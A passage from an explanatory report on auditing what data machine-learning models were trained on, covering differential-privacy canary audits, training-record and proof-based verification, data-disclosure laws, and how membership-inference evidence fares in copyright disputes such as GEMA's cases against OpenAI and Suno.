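Steinke and colleagues proved that this limit holds for each guess even when the auditor knows whether the others were right, so the number of correct guesses is statistically no better than the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. If the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, that accuracy corresponds to an ε of 2.2. After allowing for chance, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6.

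The researchers tested the method on image classifiers, using 5,000 canaries alongside the ordinary training images. The auditor could see every intermediate version of the model and insert artificial updates. For theoretical values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audits gave lower limits of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At a theoretical value of 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The limits were weaker when the auditor saw only the finished model, and fell further when the researchers added more ordinary training data. The researchers tried different numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which slightly overstates their confidence, but they give a correction.

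A low result from such an audit doesn't prove that training was private. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, use three extreme algorithms to explain why:

- One picks a record at random and publishes it. That person loses all privacy, but the auditor learns nothing about the other canaries and guesses most of them at chance.
- Another usually publishes nothing but occasionally publishes the whole dataset. A single run will probably miss the disaster.
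- The last publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of zeros and ones is odd or even. Someone who knew every entry but one could work out the missing entry. The auditor doesn't know the others and can only guess.

Keinan and colleagues call the problem in the last example interference and consider it the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD in one run. Many canaries change the same parameters at once, so their effects are hard to separate. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) tries to select canaries that are easy to detect but interfere little with one another. Earlier methods reduced each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) instead uses the roughly bell-shaped distribution of the scores to get tighter limits from the same kind of audit.

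### Privacy audits of language models

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the one-run method to language models they fine-tuned with a theoretical ε of 4. They made 1,000 canaries and inserted about half into the training data. Their most reliable canaries ended in a special token that appeared nowhere else in the data. A model's response to such a token is very different after training on it, so even a simple loss score can reveal whether the canary was included.

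Across six models, the audits found lower limits on ε of 0.25 to 1.08 at 99% confidence, while canaries made of random tokens gave a limit of zero in the main comparison. If the proof is correct, the true value lies between the measured limit and 4. The highest measured limit would have refuted a claim that ε was 0.5, but the audit can't confirm that 4 is right. It could never have produced a limit of 4, because even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 2.99 at the same confidence level.

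In these runs, the model trained on each canary about 100 times. The limit fell to zero when it trained on each canary about once. It also fell to zero when the researchers trained the model to predict every token, as developers do in pre-training, instead of only the canary's last token. The method therefore best suits fine-tuning with many passes over the data.

A special token could never appear in a customer's e-mail, so some developers may want more natural canaries. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write fictional office e-mails at a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. The e-mails roughly resembled real messages but contained odd phrases that a model could memorise.

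In one experiment, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on e-mails from the energy company Enron, using DP-SGD with so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically meaningless. Each canary appeared once. Only the machine-written canaries showed leakage above an ε of 1.1, which corresponds to a test with a 75% TPR at a 25% FPR. Random tokens, real e-mails, templates and repeated rare word pairs all stayed below that level. An audit using only those other canaries might have passed a model that offered almost no formal protection. The experiment did not test Panda and colleagues' special tokens. Its leakage figure is also an estimate at the best threshold, which is less reliable than a guaranteed lower bound.

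They also found that synthetic data can carry traces of private text. They had a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model write 100,000 e-mails, trained a second model on them, and could still detect the original canaries in the second model. A developer who trained only on synthetic text may therefore have indirectly used the data behind it.

A privacy guarantee for fine-tuning doesn't cover earlier training stages. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1B with an ε of 8. Their strongest attack had an average AUC of 0.78 when the fine-tuning text resembled the model's pre-training data and 0.73 when it did not. Whether the text itself had been in the pre-training data made little difference. The practical risk can therefore differ at the same ε, and a developer who reports an ε should say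 which training stage it covers.

### Checking the developer's records

Canaries show how training treats planted text, but they can't establish what other text the developer trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checking the developer's own account of the training against saved versions of the model.

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every document. It combines these with a random number to make a seed, which determines both the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order.
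2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints. It later gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints.
3. For each checkpoint, the auditor measures the loss on a sample of the documents that the developer says it has just used. Models briefly overfit to recent text, so the loss on these documents should have dropped more than the loss on held-out ones.
4. The auditor looks for unusually large parameter changes between checkpoints, retrains the model over the suspicious stretches and a few random ones, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

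The seed stops a developer from inventing a more respectable dataset afterwards, because the checkpoints would not match the order the new dataset requires. The new tests sampled 1% of the documents and used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining.

The loss measurements can also reveal skipped documents. Suppose the auditor sets a threshold for the drop in loss so that 10% of held-out documents fall below it. If only 1% of the documents in a stretch of training fall below the threshold, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the documents in that stretch. If 5% do, the developer may have skipped up to half, and the auditor should retrain that stretch.

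Choi and colleagues tested these checks on a small GPT-2 model with 18 checkpoints. The checks exposed a record spliced together from two training runs and another with artificial checkpoints. They could also detect when the developer had skipped 5% of the documents in a stretch of training. Secret additions were harder to find, because the auditor can't measure the loss on documents that the developer has hidden. But adding 5% undeclared code to one stretch caused a suspicious jump in the parameters, and retraining confirmed it.

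A small addition may cause no visible jump. Retraining on different hardware also gives slightly different parameters, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies, and adding one article could easily cause a discrepancy that small. Random checks help only if undeclared additions are widespread. If 100 of 1,000 stretches contain large undeclared additions, retraining ten at random has a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only one stretch does, the chance is 1%. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect copyright violations, since these may involve only a few texts. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows all the data in advance.

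### Exact replay and signed records

If training can be replayed exactly, an auditor doesn't have to tolerate discrepancies between the replay and the original. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total, and different chips use different orders. For *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) wrote software that fixes the order of every calculation and used it to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model. They released the full pre-training data, the code and a checkpoint from every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly. One undeclared document in that step would almost certainly change the result.

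No individual could replay the whole training run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. Until the volunteers have checked every step, an addition could go unnoticed. After that, anyone can find out whether the developer used a text in pre-training by searching the published data, though few commercial developers would publish theirs.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to keep more of the process private. Their software records fingerprints of the model's parameters and data at every update, signs the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and replays randomly chosen updates as a check. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Liu and Sharma criticise checks like Choi and colleagues' because a model can show all the expected signs of training on the declared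 data and still have trained on something else.

A verifier with access to the training data can ask whether it included a particular text. A verifier who has only the finished model is protected only against undeclared data, not against a false claim that the developer withheld a text. The practical version also depends on the developer being unable to forge the recording software. Fingerprints match only identical text, so an answer of "absent" doesn't rule out a copy that differs by a comma.

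### Proofs about a secret model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer publishes sealed commitments to its data and model, proves that training on that data produced the model, and then answers auditors' queries. This would be close to ideal, but proving every step of training is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes per step for a small image network. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months to prove.

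Liang and colleagues instead prove facts about the finished model. The developer first commits to the model's parameters, so it can't change them later. The auditor then chooses a text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main calculations for 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

This could give auditors reliable scores from a company that no longer returns token probabilities. An owner could then run a rank test on a canary with 1,000 candidates in about a day and a half, if each candidate needed its own proof. This doesn't prove which data the developer used, and a low loss is still weak evidence of membership. The auditor would also need assurance that the company serves customers the same model.

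*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses secure hardware, a protected part of a processor, to generate the noise for DP-SGD and update the model. Ordinary graphics chips do most of the computation, and the protected part rechecks random samples of it. This would verify that the developer followed the private procedure, which a canary audit can't do. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the equivalent protection on graphics chips does not yet work across several chips at once, while the largest training runs use thousands.

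### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary is much less detailed than these methods need. The European Commission's template covers the names of large public datasets, the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content, the use of licensed, user and synthetic data, and the total size within very broad ranges. It doesn't require a list of individual works.

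California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their datasets. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also say whether it bought or licensed the data and whether it used synthetic data.

These are the main kinds of statement that an auditor could test:

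| Statement | What could contradict it | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer crawled a listed site | A complete replay that finds none of the site's pages | A canary that only this site published; training records |
| The data contain no copyrighted works | Long extracts from a protected book | A complete replay and a search of the data |
| The data contain no personal information | Extraction of a real person's details | A complete replay and a search of the data |
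| The developer collected nothing after a certain date | Reliable knowledge of later events | Dated records and a complete replay |
| The data are of a stated size | Checkpoints that reveal skipped or added data | A complete replay |
| The developer removed a certain kind of text | Traces of randomised documents added before filtering | A replay of the filtering and a search of what remained |
| The developer used no synthetic data | Traces of another model's watermark | Records of where each document came from |
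| The developer licensed the data | Contracts | Contracts |

Neither rule requires developers to state an ε, so a differential privacy audit tests only promises they make voluntarily. A proof of the loss on chosen texts would let an auditor look for a canary in a closed model, though it does not settle any row by itself.

The summaries can also be too vague to contradict. If a small newspaper finds its canary in a model, the developer's EU summary may still be accurate, because the newspaper's site may not be among the top 10% of domains. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) adds that membership is a fuzzy concept, and argues that disclosure rules should also cover where data came from and how the developer processed it. For example, a developer that excluded a publisher's site could then state in its summary whether it had also removed copies of the publisher's articles from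 other sites.

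## Using audit results in disputes

Both sides in a lawsuit have financial reasons to be selective with evidence, so neither can take the other's on trust. The developer may disclose little about its training data, and the rights holder may present only its most striking results. A judge, who is usually not a statistician, must then decide how much weight to give an audit result.

### Accuser, model owner and judge

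*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a copyright dispute as a protocol with three parties. The accuser, who can query the model but not inspect it, submits a text with a membership score and claims that the model's owner trained on the text. The owner wants to avoid liability and may have reworded its training texts before using them. The judge cannot see the training data and decides by comparing the score with a fixed threshold.

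In US federal courts, expert evidence has to be reliable before a judge will admit it. Ertan and colleagues turn part of this requirement into a mathematical condition. Let $A(x)$ be the score of a text $x$, and let $T(x)$ be the same text in different words. The test is robust if, for every rewording that keeps the meaning,

$$|A(x)-A(T(x))|<\varepsilon$$

A text whose score exceeds the threshold by at least ε then gets the same verdict however someone rewords it.

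To measure how rewording affects existing tests, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three passes over texts from five sources. They fine-tuned other copies on versions reworded by language models, then tested every copy with the original wording. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, rewording lowered the average AUC of eight attacks from 0.66–0.69 to 0.56–0.60. The best attack, which used a reference model, identified 12% to 20% of members at a 1% FPR before rewording and 3% to 8% after. The models trained on reworded text still answered questions about the content about as well as those trained on the original text. When the researchers updated all the parameters, the attacks still had an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 after rewording.

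Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference is insufficient on its own as evidence in a copyright dispute. Their experiment mainly shows that tests miss reworded texts, which gives developers a way to avoid detection. Rewording doesn't cause positive results for developers who never used the text, so a positive result can still be useful evidence if the test's false positive rate is sound. A negative result becomes even weaker evidence that the developer didn't use the text.

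The robustness condition also has a drawback, because a test that gave every rewording the same score could not distinguish a model trained on a novel from one trained on a detailed summary of it. Someone who claims that the developer copied particular sentences needs a test sensitive to wording.

### Refuting a claim with a training log

A developer may also answer a membership claim with a log that lists the batch of examples used at each training step and the resulting parameters. An outsider can repeat a step and compare the result with the logged parameters.

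*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed that a dishonest model owner could forge a training log. The owner replaces each batch containing the disputed example with one that lacks it but changes the parameters in almost the same way. The forged log seems to show that the owner could have produced nearly the same model without the example. This works regardless of which membership test the accuser used or how low its false positive rate was.

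The researchers tried this on image classifiers with fewer than 6 million parameters. They counted a forgery as successful if membership tests had the same outcome on the original and forged models. Forgery succeeded for at least 98.8% of examples in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs. It does not work for outliers, because no combination of the other examples changes the parameters in the same way.

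Kong and colleagues argue that a log of this kind raises reasonable doubt, so nobody can "go to court" with a membership inference result. But most copyright suits are civil cases, in which a US plaintiff only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. The forged log shows that training without the example was possible, not that it happened. And if any developer could produce such a log whether or not it had used the text, the log should not sway a judge either way.

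A careful expert can probably detect the existing forgeries. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much the parameters differ when someone honestly repeats a training step on different hardware or software. The errors in forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an expert who sets the tolerance at the level of the honest errors would reject the forged log. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid batch with exactly the same effect is computationally infeasible even for simple models, but have not proved it. A developer can avoid this dispute by publishing a fingerprint of its data before training, as Choi and colleagues propose.

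### What courts have relied on

In the best-known cases, the evidence of training has come from long passages of output or from the developers themselves.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. An exhibit to its complaint contained 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the opening of an article, continued it nearly word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had fed the model parts of the articles. In April 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims proceed. At that stage the judge had to assume the newspaper's allegations were true, so the decision did not settle how strong the examples were as evidence. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, by Authors Alliance, reports that the combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026.

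A German court has gone further. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data, so the court used the outputs to decide whether the models still contained them. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judgment of a regional court in Munich, found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics.

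GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", with web search turned off, and the replies contained recognisable versions of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that a user can provoke almost any output, and demonstrated this with a puzzle of 13 questions. These asked for things like another word for "without breath" and the result of 6 times 6, and the answers together made two lines from each of two songs. LG München I thought this example helped GEMA, because OpenAI had needed a long series of leading questions to get four lines, while GEMA's lawyers had got recognisable lyrics just by asking for them. The court ruled out chance as an explanation because of the length and complexity of the lyrics, but did not calculate an error rate.

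OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still undecided at the end of July 2026, when the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that GEMA had won a second case, against the music generator Suno. That ruling was not yet final either.

In the Suno case, Munich Regional Court I (2026) recorded that the training data had included the six songs in dispute, which Suno had copied from YouTube. GEMA again used outputs to argue that the model had memorised the songs. It prompted the model with the complete original lyrics, the title and the style, then compared the generated music with the originals. Suno objected that lyrics largely determine a song's rhythm and melodic contour.

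In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator, Stability AI accepted that it had trained on at least some of Getty's pictures, so Getty didn't have to prove this by testing the model. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that the Suno ruling directly contradicts this view. The High Court later gave Getty permission to appeal.

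In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued over books used to train Claude. The judge ruled in 2025 that training on the books was lawful. Ertan and colleagues point out that the ruling relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* in *The Rio Times*.

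None of these rulings decided whether a membership inference result can prove training. The court in the OpenAI case came closest, noting that when the training data are unknown, researchers can use perplexity and entropy to measure how certain a model is of its output, since a model tends to be very certain of memorised text. The court didn't need this method because OpenAI had not denied using the lyrics. A court that did need it would also have to consider how certain the model is of similar text it never trained on.

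### From a p-value to a probability

A p-value describes how surprising a result would be if the developer had not trained on the text. To weigh the result as evidence, a judge also needs to know how likely it would be if the developer had. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{\Pr(\text{result}\mid\text{trained on the text})}{\Pr(\text{result}\mid\text{not trained on the text})}$$

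Multiplying the odds before the test, known as the prior odds, by this ratio gives the odds after it.

The same p-value can have very different likelihood ratios. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. If $z$ is the cut-off that corresponds to the p-value, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{LR}=\exp\!\left(dz-\frac{d^2}{2}\right)$$

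The table gives the ratio for tests of different strengths:

| p-value | AUC of 0.52 | AUC of 0.70 | AUC of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 32 |

Suppose a publisher chooses one novel before testing and gets a p-value of 0.01. Other evidence puts the chance that the developer used the novel at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the test has an AUC of 0.85, the odds become about 10 to 9, a probability of 53%. If the AUC is 0.52, which is typical of simple scores on ordinary web text, the probability rises only to 12%. A p-value of 0.001 would hardly help, because a test that weak rarely gives such a result even for texts the developer used.

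The publisher therefore has to know how often its test detects text a model was trained on. That rate should be measured on models and texts like the ones in dispute, so a simulated rate like SIGIL's can't be used in its place. The developer can challenge the test's false positive rate by showing that the test also flags similar texts the developer never used, as Rezaei and Liu did with images.

Very small p-values can also mislead. Suppose a method that pools many texts gives a p-value of 10⁻³⁰, but there is a 5% chance that a mismatch between the two collections would have produced the same result even if the model hadn't been trained on the texts. The probability of the result without training is then about 5%, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20. Evidence that the collections match would strengthen the case, but a smaller p-value wouldn't, because the p-value is valid only if the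 comparison is sound.

### Testing many works and reporting the best

Now suppose the publisher tests all 200 of its novels, finds one with a p-value of 0.01 or less, and tells the court only about that one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the developer used either the whole catalogue or none of it, and that the tests are independent. If it used none, the chance of at least one such result is

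$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%$$

If the developer used all 200 novels and the test has an AUC of 0.85, such a result is practically certain. The likelihood ratio is then only 1/0.87, or 1.15, which raises the probability of use from 10% to 11%. A judge who thought the publisher had tested a single novel would put that probability above 50%.

The other 199 results matter too. At a threshold of 0.01, about 39 novels should pass if the developer used the catalogue and about two if it didn't. If only one passed, the complete results would be strong evidence that the developer did not use the whole catalogue. If 40 passed, the publisher would have a much stronger case than if it relied on its single best result.

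A publisher that wants to rely on one novel out of 200 can correct for the number of tests by dividing the p-value threshold by 200. For an overall FPR of 1%, the novel with the strongest result then needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less. If the auditor calculates p-values by ranking each novel against comparison texts, this requires at least 19,999 comparison texts. Trying several scores, prompts or versions of the model also adds to the number of tests, so ten scores on 200 novels count as 2,000 tests.

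The same problem came up in the Suno case. Munich Regional Court I recorded 338 attempts, of which 176 were for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and only four for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA said it had submitted the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly, and that other attempts had also produced infringing music. A chance match with a long extract of text, like those in the book studies, is so unlikely that 176 attempts would hardly matter. This reasoning is harder to apply to melodies because nobody has calculated how often a music model given the full lyrics would produce a similar tune without having trained on the song.

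### When to ask for training records

A request for training records can rest on weaker evidence than a verdict, because a mistaken request only makes the developer search its records unnecessarily, while a mistaken verdict may force it to pay damages. In the Suno case, GEMA argued that the developer should have to explain how the outputs came about, since outsiders have no direct access to the model.

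A membership result can support such a request if the rights holder chose the text in advance, used well-matched comparison texts and knows the test's detection rate. It is more persuasive alongside other evidence. For example, if a newspaper's server logs show that the developer's crawler downloaded an article, the probability that the model was trained on it might rise from 10% to 50%. A p-value of 0.01 from a test with an AUC of 0.70 would then raise it to 81%. Without the logs, the same result would raise it from 10% to only 32%. A single score from a test with an AUC of 0.52 doesn't justify a request by itself, and neither do a model's correct answers about a novel's plot.

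The request should name the works and ask for a search that also finds near copies. It should cover every stage of training and ask for download records made before the dispute began. Kong and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could check a training log without revealing the rest of the data to the accuser. If the developer relies on such a log, the third party should repeat some of the logged training steps, including those where the disputed text would most likely appear.

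One kind of result that can stand without the developer's records is a high rank for a secret canary that the owner drew at random and registered before publication, with the limit set in advance. A log may also be harder to forge for a canary, because a random string is an outlier by design, but nobody has tested this on a language model.

A rights holder can also present long, unpredictable passages that the model produced from prompts that did not contain them, along with evidence that it fails to reproduce comparable new texts. In a case like GEMA's against OpenAI, where the question is whether the model contains the work, these passages can be enough. When the case depends on whether the developer bought the book or downloaded a pirated copy, as the settled claims in *Bartz* did, the rights holder needs the developer's records or an admission.
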